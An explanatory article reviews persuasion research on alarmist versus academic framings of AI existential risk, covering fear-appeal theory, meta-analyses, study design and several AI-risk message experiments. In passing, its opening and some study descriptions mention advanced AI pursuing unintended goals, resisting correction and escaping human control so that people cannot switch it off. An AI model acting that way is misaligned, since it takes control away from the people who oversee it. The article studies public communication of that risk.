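# Alarmist and academic framing of existential risk from AI: what persuasion research shows

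## What are alarmist and academic framings, and how is their effect measured?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The usual argument is that the leading AI companies aim to build systems that surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, but developers do not fully understand how the systems they train work, so a very capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. Experts disagree about how likely this is. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.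 Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer control their own future.

An alarmist framing of existential risk from AI uses vivid, urgent and unqualified language to arouse fear. An academic framing presents the risk in a neutral tone, with evidence, argument, expert sources and stated uncertainty. Researchers have only recently begun to test how these framings affect audiences, and their findings depend a good deal on which features of a text they vary and how they measure the effect.

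### Two framings and the features they bundle

"Alarmist" is usually a criticism, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about who deserves it. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with "serious discussion" of actual risks. The philosopher Huw Price objected that the people they dismissed included leading scientists in the field. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price argued that a warning about a disaster on this scale deserves a hearing even if the disaster is unlikely. When "alarmist" describes only a style, it leaves open whether the alarm is justified.

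Climate scientists had the same debate earlier. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, checked terms such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" against the evidence and judged them broadly consistent with it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that scientists' habit of restraint leads them to make forecasts that are too mild. For instance, the UN's climate panel predicted in 2001 that sea levels would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

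The best-known warning about AI is alarming in content but sober in form. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no image, date, probability or remedy, and its weight comes almost entirely from who signed it. The publicity and news coverage quickly became less restrained. The Center's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Vincent described the signatories as "screaming in unison" in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, published by the Australian broadcaster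 ABC.

A writer can make one feature of a message more alarming without changing the others. Two invented warnings show how many features there are.

> An invented alarmist version reads, "Within ten years, machines far smarter than us will slip out of our control, and you and everyone you love will die. The companies know it. They are racing for the cliff anyway, and nobody is at the brakes."

> An invented academic version might read, "Many AI researchers consider it possible that advanced AI will lead to human extinction, though their estimates differ widely and rest on limited evidence. Independent safety testing before release could reduce the risk."

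| Feature | Alarmist version | Academic version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Fear and anger | Neutral |
| Vividness | A cliff, the death of loved ones | An abstract outcome |
| Certainty | "Will", with a deadline | "Possible", with a note on disagreement |
| Source | An anonymous voice | AI researchers |
| Remedy | None | Safety testing before release |
| Theme | Extinction | Extinction |

The alarmist and academic versions of a message share a theme, but a campaigner could change the theme too. The message tests behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with 1,063 respondents, compared extinction with other themes such as jobs and children. Any remedy the message offers also matters because, in much of the theory about fear, its effect on an audience depends on whether people believe they can do something about the threat.

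Real warnings are seldom as purely alarmist or academic as the invented pair. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage opens with a hedged, academic-style claim that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", then calls for immediate measures "With the clock ticking". Within two sentences, it combines urgency, a vivid comparison, some stated uncertainty and the outline of a remedy.

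This bundling limits what an experiment can establish. Suppose that readers of the invented academic version end up more worried than readers of the alarmist one. The cause could be the researchers, the hedging or the remedy, and the result would not show which. Fong and Grimmer prove in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that assigning whole texts to people at random does not identify the effect of one feature of the text, because other features may vary along with it. They reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and found that 97 per cent used only one text per condition. They propose writing many versions of each message, so that the peculiarities of any one text average out.

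Changing only one feature of a text is also hard. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that respondents who learn one thing about a scenario revise their assumptions about the rest. For example, people who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their guess about where it is. Similarly, a reader who sees a calm paragraph about extinction may infer that a scientist wrote it, even if the text doesn't mention one.

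### What a message can change

A warning can succeed on one outcome and fail on another, so researchers have to choose which to measure. Risk perception is how likely and how severe a person judges the danger to be. Credibility is whether the person believes the message and trusts its source; a reader can be frightened and still think the writer exaggerates. Policy support is agreement with a particular measure, such as federal regulation of AI companies. Intention is what people say they will do, such as write to a legislator, and behaviour is what they then do. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems a person cares about, which is different from how worried they say they are when asked about it.

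Survey questions often fail to separate these outcomes. Pollsters have asked respondents whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, and Kestin and Soares put it to the audience of a public talk at Harvard, 93 per cent of whom agreed before the talk began. People can agree with the sentence without supporting any law, so their answers are weak evidence of policy support. They also do not have to weigh AI against housing or health care, so their answers reveal little about salience.

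Hou and colleagues asked the 97 readers of their Doomsday packet a wider range of questions, and the effect varied by question. Readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a ratio of about 37. But the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk, and views on how responsible users and developers are for AI's harms hardly changed. Asking only about society would have made the packet seem more persuasive.

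### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

The cheapest way to measure persuasion is to show people a message and ask whether it changed their minds. In a 2025 pilot, Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, did this with 100 people in the United States, 80 from the online panel Prolific and 20 from among his friends and family. Each read one of four short texts, 25 readers to a text:

- a summary of expert concern;
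- an explanation of how AI systems may take their goals too literally;
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old heir must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company;
- a story in which people gradually lose control to AI.

Reading and answering took about three minutes on average. Among respondents, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 19 per cent reported no change and 2 per cent said they were less concerned. Eighty-one per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

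These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody in the pilot read a neutral text, so there is nothing to compare the 79 per cent with. The answer scale had one option for less concern and three for more, so random answers would have come out as "more concerned" three times in five. The question is also misleading. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people who are asked "did this make you more or less supportive?" often report how supportive they are, not how much their view has changed.

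One of Graham and Coppock's tests concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87 per cent said the accusation made them less likely to vote for him. Graham and Coppock also ran an experiment in which only some respondents learned of the accusation. It made practically no difference to Democrats, who did not support him anyway, but it lowered his support among Republicans by about two points on a seven-point scale, although most of them had said it changed nothing. Across 20 such comparisons, which the paper's later *Errata* left unchanged, self-reported change was in the opposite direction from the experimental effect 12 times.

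Wilson's 79 per cent therefore includes both people whose views the text changed and people who were already worried and used the question to say so. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. In a test from SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 17 per cent of respondents were counted as more concerned about COVID with this wording, compared with 39 per cent with the direct question. MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets, ranks messages but does not measure whether any of them changed people's minds.

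In a pre-post design, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after the message and calculate the difference, so they don't have to ask people whether their views changed. Kestin and Soares used this design at the Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. They matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room. The average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and the rest did not change it.

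That is better evidence of a change in opinion than Wilson's, but it doesn't show what caused the change. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments and how much from thinking about the subject for an hour or seeing the question a second time. Kestin and Soares mention social pressure as another possible cause, since people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel they ought to report one, even anonymously. The Doomsday result has the same weakness, because Hou and colleagues compared those readers only with their own earlier answers. They also used different questions about safety testing before and after, so part of that drop may come from the change in questions.

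A survey experiment randomly assigns people to read different messages. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, researchers can treat a later difference between them as the effect of the message plus random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reported an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three versions of an article on AI risk or to a control group. Second viewings, the day's news and a general tendency to worry affect every group alike on average, so they cancel out when the groups are compared.

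Researchers usually express the difference as an effect size, in standard deviations. Suppose that 300 people read a warning about AI, 300 others read an article about gardening, and all of them then rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10. The warning group averages 5.5 and the gardening group 5.0. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 2.5. The effect size is

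d = (5.5 − 5.0) / 2.5 = 0.2.

An effect of d = 0.2 is small by convention. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the warning would be the more worried of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The estimate is more reliable with more participants. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on d is about ±0.16, so an effect of 0.2 is probably real, but with 25 in each group it is about ±0.55, and the same result could easily be noise.

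Wilson's comparison of his four texts had this problem. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text on literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. But differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if all four texts had the same effect. Wilson also interprets his effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as the amount by which reading the texts raised concern, but f measures how far apart the four texts' averages are relative to the spread of individual answers. It can be calculated from his F statistic of 1.67, using 3 (four texts minus one) and 96 (one hundred readers minus four) as the degrees of freedom: f = √(1.67 × 3/96) ≈ 0.228. Measuring how much the texts raised concern would have required a neutral text for comparison.

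Randomisation does not stop respondents from giving the answer they think the researcher wants, which economists and political scientists call an experimenter demand effect. The evidence on how much this matters is fairly reassuring. In the experiments behind *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which had more than 12,000 participants, researchers told some people what the study was meant to find, and the measured effects stayed the same. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately hinted at the desired answer in 11 standard tasks and put the likely distortion at no more than 0.13 standard deviations on average. In the gardening example, that would be a third of a point on the worry scale, which is modest but not negligible beside an effect of half a point. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* mainly concludes that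 good design normally deals with the problem. Asking people, straight after a page of warnings, whether the page worked is still a poor way to measure its effect.

Even a well-run survey experiment measures opinion only minutes after people read the message. The strongest design adds a follow-up some weeks later to check whether the difference between the two groups has lasted. Researchers still need the control group then, because AI is constantly in the news and anyone's worry may rise in the meantime without the message. People also drop out between surveys. If those whom the warning annoyed drop out, the remaining readers will look more persuaded than the whole group was, so researchers have to compare who left each group. A follow-up can also record behaviour, such as whether people have written to a legislator since.

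## When do fear appeals work?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them about a threat. Examples include an advertisement showing a smoker's diseased lung and an article telling readers that AI will kill them. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly on personal health. On average, the messages persuade people a little, but researchers disagree about how often they change behavior. Researchers also disagree about whether frightening people without offering a remedy is harmful or just less effective. This matters for AI because many warnings about extinction offer no remedy.

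### The early theories

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students a talk on dental hygiene, in versions that aroused different amounts of fear. The mildest version changed the students' attitudes more than the most frightening one did, and the change was more likely to last. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, lists the reactions to alarming messages that Janis and Feshbach identified. Some people stop paying attention, some turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, and others avoid the subject, for instance by forgetting the message or playing down the danger.

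The evidence that moderately frightening warnings work best is weak. The dental study suggested that fear and persuasion follow an inverted U, which is plausible because too little fear gives people no reason to act and too much makes them defensive. But when researchers repeated the study, the stronger version did better. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 21 samples in which experimenters had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, with a margin of error of ±0.29), whereas they would have done clearly worse if the relationship were an inverted U.

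An average like this can hide a peak for each individual. If one reader responds best to a mild warning and another to a strong one, their combined curve may look flat. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites newer studies that compared the same people at different levels of fear and found an inverted U. So a warning can probably be too frightening for a particular reader, but no level of fear is known to be too high for a whole audience.

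Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory (1975) shifted attention from fear to the judgements that go with it. In this theory, a warning prompts people to consider how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended action would prevent it. Later versions added self-efficacy, which is people's belief that they can carry out the action, and the drawbacks of acting. For example, a smoker may accept that lung cancer is terrible and that quitting would protect her, but still not intend to quit because she doubts she can.

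### Witte's model, step by step

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model (1992) to explain why fear appeals fail as well as why they succeed. She drew on Rogers and on Howard Leventhal, who had argued that people may respond to a frightening message by trying to control the danger or their own fear. Her model describes what leads people to do one or the other.

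Suppose a gardener cuts her hand on a rusty fork and then reads a leaflet about tetanus. She first appraises the threat by considering its severity, meaning how bad tetanus would be, and her susceptibility, meaning how likely she is to get it. If she thinks the cut is too small to matter, she loses interest and the leaflet has no effect.

If the threat of tetanus seems real to someone, she becomes afraid and considers what she could do about it. Response efficacy is her belief that the vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is her belief that she can get vaccinated, which depends on things like whether the clinic is open and whether she can face the needle.

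If she believes both, she controls the danger by going to the clinic. If she doubts either, she sees no way to reduce it but is still afraid, so she controls the fear instead by changing how she thinks about the leaflet. Witte therefore expects a scarier leaflet to help readers who believe in the remedy and to make the others more defensive.

Many warnings don't mention a remedy. According to Witte, people then judge their chances of avoiding the harm from past experience and what they already believe. This works well enough for tetanus, since most people know there is a vaccine, but less well for extinction from AI, because hardly anyone has experience of preventing anything similar.

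People can control their fear in several ways:

- Avoidance means staying away from the message, for instance by closing the article.
- Suppression means taking in the message and then refusing to think about it.
- Denial means rejecting the information, for instance as exaggerated.
- Reappraisal means accepting the information but finding a reason not to worry, such as a belief that engineers will fix the problem in time.
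- Reactance means resisting because the message feels like pressure. People may get angry with the sender, or do the opposite of what the sender wants in order to assert their freedom.

Denial of AI risk is especially hard to measure. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, asked people whether information about the causes of diseases such as cancer and diabetes was exaggerated. Anyone who says yes is denying well-established facts. But someone who says that a warning about AI is exaggerated may be fending off fear, or may have considered the arguments and disagreed, as some experts do, and their questionnaire answers would be the same in either case.

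Defensive reactions also don't always stop people from acting. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a study of smokers in four countries, in which those who showed more reactance to cigarette labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. In their own data, suppression was the only defensive reaction associated with a weaker intention to change. People who felt more able to change were more likely to deny the information, the opposite of what Witte's model would predict. These are correlations, so they don't show causation, but a defensive reader may still have taken in the warning.

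Cigarette packs provide a better test of the model. Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers' Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings*, randomly assigned 3,297 smokers to see one version of a pack. Some saw a short text warning on the side, others saw text and a picture on the front, and others saw the same text and picture with an added explanation. The smokers then rated how likely they were to try to quit in the next 30 days.

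In an earlier study, the US Food and Drug Administration tested 36 pictorial cigarette warnings on two age groups, and only 6 of the 72 comparisons showed a stronger intention to quit. Romer and colleagues found that stronger warnings raised the intention to quit among smokers who felt relatively able to quit and lowered it among those who felt relatively unable. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the warnings seemed to have no effect on average.

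This fits Witte's model, but Romer and colleagues could randomly assign only which pack each smoker saw, not how confident each smoker was. The less confident smokers may have reacted badly because they smoked more or had smoked for longer.

### What the meta-analyses found

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), which averaged the results of many experiments, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Efficacy information also helped. Bigsby and Albarracín converted the results into standard deviations and found that telling people the remedy works raised intentions by 0.34 across 24 studies and changed behaviour by 0.26 across 12. Telling people they could carry it out had almost the same effects. Witte and Allen also found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, and warned practitioners that such messages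 could backfire.

Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed more research, covering 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw the more frightening message moved towards its recommendation by d = 0.29, a small effect.

The effect was roughly twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement (0.43) as when it did not (0.21), which supports part of Witte's theory. But messages without an efficacy statement still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

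Bigsby and Albarracín examined which kind of efficacy information matters. They excluded attitudes and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a statement that the remedy works and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because experimenters have rarely separated the two kinds of information. Only one of the 84 papers in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis varied self-efficacy on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín acknowledge that readers may also have needed no reassurance about simple actions. Telling people that they can use a condom adds little if they already know it.

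Results can vary a lot between experiments. Smalec and Klingle (2000) used frightening messages to try to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. In one message they reassured readers that asking for help would be easy, and in another they warned that it would be hard. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that, compared with a weaker warning, the reassuring version increased help-seeking by 1.40 and the discouraging one reduced it by 0.60, but each comparison involved only 22 people. In an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), with 40 women in each comparison, a frightening message worked best with no efficacy information.

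The averages also measure the effect of frightening messages more than the effect of fear. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. In those samples, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. A campaigner who checks only whether a warning scared people could easily overestimate how much it persuaded them.

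### The dispute over the evidence

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2013, looking only at behaviour. Across eight studies, frightening messages had an effect of 0.11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). But in six studies, strong fear appeals changed behaviour more when efficacy was high than when it was low (d = 0.31). In a 2018 paper on what they called "the false belief in fear appeals", Kok and colleagues argued that practitioners scare people because it seems intuitively right, and that doing so works only in very rare cases.

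Their paper drew seven published replies, including one by White and Albarracín. Dolores Albarracín also co-authored both large recent meta-analyses, which share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had used separate data.

Part of the dispute is about how to read eight studies that together found an effect on behaviour of 0.11 (p = 0.22). That p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.18, so the true effect could be slightly negative or as high as 0.29. The effect is probably modest, but the studies do not show that fear appeals fail to change behaviour. Their results are also consistent with the 0.21 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without a remedy.

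Tannenbaum and colleagues merged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure, which Simpson criticises. They also reported behaviour separately in an appendix, although Simpson says they did not, and the results were similar overall. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed behaviour, with an effect between 0.24 and 0.63. Messages that stressed only severity had a less certain effect, between −0.08 and 0.42.

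Simpson's other objection is stronger. The experiments compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, not with a different approach, such as teaching people how to change a habit. So a fear appeal can work better than no message and still be a poor use of a campaign's money.

Both sides agree that people should learn what they can do about the threat, but such advice does not always help. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned people in Mexico and Chile to versions of an online Red Cross course on preventing serious diseases. One version covered only the dangers, and the other two added advice on how to change, placed before or after the frightening videos. All three groups were about equally likely to say they would change their habits. With only 67 to 84 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of 0.2 or 0.3, but it ruled out a large benefit from adding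 advice to this course.

The meta-analyses make it unlikely that fear without a remedy usually backfires. The cigarette study suggests that it can backfire for people who feel helpless, which an average over everyone would hide. If most of the audience for warnings about AI feels helpless, the results for the least confident smokers may be a better guide than the overall average.

### From intentions to action

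Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they did. This gap is also large in vaccination research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 articles with 27,323 respondents. Nine of the 13 studies that tested attitudes to vaccination found an effect, and 18 of the 38 that tested intentions to get vaccinated found a clear increase.

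Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many then got the vaccine.

These counts are a rough guide. A small study can miss a real effect, so 18 out of 38 does not mean fear failed in the other 20. Many of the studies also compared two ways of putting the same point, such as "if you are unvaccinated, you may fall ill" and "if you are vaccinated, you will stay healthy". Those studies tested whether bad news persuades better than good news, not whether fear persuades at all.

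Limbu and Huhmann cite meta-analyses in which intentions explain only 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who mean to get vaccinated, for example, may find a long queue or forget. In the same meta-analyses, a moderate-to-large change in intentions led to a small-to-moderate change in behaviour. A typical fear appeal has a small effect on intentions, so we should expect its effect on behaviour to be smaller still.

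Some real campaigns seem to have changed behaviour, though not always among the people they targeted. Simpson describes a study by Tay and Ozanne of a frightening drink-driving campaign in New Zealand. Fatal crashes fell among women aged 15 to 34 and men aged 35 to 54, but not among young men, the main target. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so other changes on the roads may explain part of the result.

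One reason for the gap may be that fear rarely causes action directly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis, discusses an alternative proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who think emotions mainly help people learn from what they have done. A driver who gets a fright overtaking on a dangerous bend learns not to do it again. People cannot learn about extinction this way because nobody survives it, so they could only learn from smaller accidents with AI.

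### What a warning about AI leaves out

The table shows which of Witte's four parts appear in the two invented warnings from the previous section and in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

| Part | Invented alarmist warning | Invented academic warning | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | "You and everyone you love will die" | Human extinction | Extinction, comparable to pandemics and nuclear war |
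| Susceptibility | Certain, "within ten years" | Possible, but estimates differ widely | A risk, with no probability or date |
| Response efficacy | None: "nobody is at the brakes" | Safety testing "could reduce the risk" | "Mitigating" implies a remedy but names none |
| Self-efficacy | None | None | None |

All three warnings describe a severe threat without giving readers anything to do about it. The alarmist warning is the riskiest in Witte's terms because it makes the threat seem both certain and unstoppable. The academic warning offers a remedy, but only companies and governments can carry it out. The Center for AI Safety's statement called for a "global priority", so it understandably gave ordinary readers no task, but many of them saw it.

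An invented warning that fills in all four parts might look like this:

> "Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, perhaps within your lifetime. A law requiring independent safety tests would make that less likely. Your representative votes on one next month, and calling the office takes two minutes."

The last sentence is easy to write, but the middle one is harder to write honestly. Researchers can measure how well a vaccine protects people, but nobody has measured how much safety testing would reduce the risk of extinction. Experts will object if the writer overstates the benefit, while proper hedging may lead readers to conclude that the remedy is too uncertain to bother with.

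A frightening message can also make people doubt the remedy it proposes. If the "Doomsday" packet caused the drop in confidence in safety testing among readers in Hou and colleagues' study, then describing the danger vividly can make it harder to persuade people that testing would help.

### Why a collective risk may be different

Nearly all the evidence concerns threats that people can reduce for themselves. About 80 per cent of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. A tetanus vaccine protects a person whatever anyone else does, but someone worried about extinction from AI can only try to influence companies and governments, and will succeed only if many others do the same.

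An example with made-up numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose that Maria thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, that a safety law would halve that chance, and that a letter from her would make the law one in a million more likely to pass. Writing the letter reduces her own risk of dying by

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.000000025,

or one in 40 million. As a way of protecting herself, the letter is almost worthless. But it reduces the risk by the same amount for everyone else. Across 8 billion people, that is equivalent to saving 200 lives on average. Maria has a good reason to write if she cares about other people, and almost none if she is only afraid for herself. A message that makes her afraid of her own death may therefore appeal to the wrong motive.

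The evidence on fear appeals about collective risks is mixed and too limited to settle whether they work. Fear appeals about the environment had an effect of only 0.06 in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, based on 11 comparisons and 2,228 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, based on 13 samples, but with a margin of error of about ±0.2. They also counted attitudes, which Bigsby and Albarracín did not. That may explain the difference if these messages change what people think more than what they do.

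Self-efficacy may also matter more for AI than it did in the health experiments. Most people know how to floss, so telling them that they can do it probably changes little, but far fewer know how to influence a law about AI or believe that they could.

The outcomes differ too, because campaigners on AI often want people to support a policy, and agreeing with a policy in a survey takes no effort or confidence. A frightened person can support regulation without believing that they could help bring it about. So a warning with no self-efficacy message might increase support for regulation but still leave people unwilling to do anything for it.

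Health research gives campaigners who want action some reason to ask for a single act, such as a phone call about one vote. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways.

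## Does a frightening AI warning persuade more than a measured one?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either an alarmist or an academic version of the same warning about existential risk from AI. The nearest studies suggest that a frightening article raises people's sense of the risk more than a hopeful one does, but wins no more support for regulation. Most differences between styles are small, and few researchers varied a text's style without also varying its content.

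### The closest tests

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to testing this, but with AI experts rather than the general public. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Each participant was randomly given one of four excerpts. The first, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Field chose the second, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

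Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the magazine article drew similar responses, but the experts rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the warnings. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", though Field does not say which excerpt this person read.

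Field suggests that the experts barely moved because they hold settled worldviews, but the study was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per excerpt. With groups that small, a comparison between two excerpts has a margin of error of about ±0.6 standard deviations. Asking the same questions beforehand would narrow it somewhat, but the study could still have missed a moderate advantage for either style. Russell and Aschenbrenner also made different arguments, and Russell is the more eminent scientist, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of tone.

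Wilson's pilot allows a similar comparison among ordinary readers. The most academic of its four texts was a summary of expert concern, which cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers and lists well-known signatories of an open letter. The story about gradual loss of control ends with AI systems running everything and humans unable to turn them off. On Wilson's scale from −1 to 3, the story's readers reported a rise in concern 0.36 points larger than the summary's readers did, and a rise in support for regulation 0.48 points larger. With so few readers, both gaps could easily be chance. People also spent about four minutes on the story and its questions and a minute and a half on the summary, so any real advantage might come from the extra time.

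### Fear against hope

The largest relevant experiment on existential risk, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, had 1,200 American participants. Johanna Roniger ran it for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles, with roughly 300 people in each group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The frightening article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

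The frightening article raised risk perception the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Participants rated existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely it was within five and ten years. The groups differed significantly, and in the same order, on all these measures. Among those who read the frightening article, 9 per cent gave the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

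The frightening article had no such lead in support for regulation. Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

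Roniger also asked readers about a six-month pause on certain AI development, after giving them a short overview of different opinions about it. The frightening article had the strongest effect on their answers. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support a pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Readers who learn that promising safety work is under way may see less need to stop.

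Finally, participants said how likely they were to look for more information about AI risk, or start a conversation about it, in the next six months. The hopeful and the frightening articles both raised these intentions slightly. People who felt a strong emotion of either kind were more likely to say they would do these things. Roniger did not check whether participants later did them.

### Why fear did not win on every outcome

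Roniger's explanation is that the frightening article had two opposing effects. It made people more afraid, which went with seeing a greater risk, but they also found it less credible, which went with seeing a smaller one. Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose that the frightening article raises fear by 1 point more than the hopeful article does, and that each point of fear adds 0.5 points to perceived risk. Suppose also that it scores 0.6 points lower on credibility, and that each point of credibility adds another 0.5. Its overall advantage is then

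(1 × 0.5) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.2.

In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article raised risk perception more than the hopeful one, even though it lost credibility. Fear alone would have given it an advantage of 0.5, but the loss of credibility cancelled more than half of that. If it had lost a full point of credibility, it would have done no better than the hopeful article.

Support for regulation also depended on how effective people thought it would be. Fear was still associated with more support for an agency. But readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would work better, and they found the article more credible. These differences at least partly explain why it did as well as the frightening one. This fits Witte's model, in which a frightened person also needs to believe in the remedy. The hopeful article described attempts to solve the problem, which gave readers a reason to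 think a regulator could help.

These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between the articles, because Roniger assigned the articles at random but not the readers' fear, trust or faith in regulation. Readers who already thought AI was dangerous would probably have found any warning scarier and more credible. They would also have rated the risk highly, so fear and credibility may look more influential in the data than they are.

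Another weakness is that Roniger used only one article for each emotional tone. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, asked whether some other property of the articles could have produced the results. Roniger replied that she had written all three herself to keep them comparable, but that there were "most certainly other differences" between them. Partly for this reason, she had asked participants what emotions they felt. Their answers help to check that the frightening article frightened people, but the other differences could still have affected the results.

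One of those differences was part of the design. The hopeful article included information about safety efforts that the frightening article left out, so the two differed in content as well as tone. The experiment compares a warning without a remedy to a warning with one, at least as much as it compares fear to calm. The hopeful article was also meant to arouse an emotion, so it was not academic. A neutral article that mentioned the same safety efforts might have done better or worse than either.

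Roniger also acknowledges that she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and found it hard to choose between statistical methods, which makes it more likely that some significant results are flukes. She asks readers to treat the results with caution and says she could not base solid recommendations on this study alone. The finding that fear raises risk perception is the most believable, because it held across several measures. The finding that a hopeful article is better for winning regulation is much weaker, because the data show only that it was not clearly worse.

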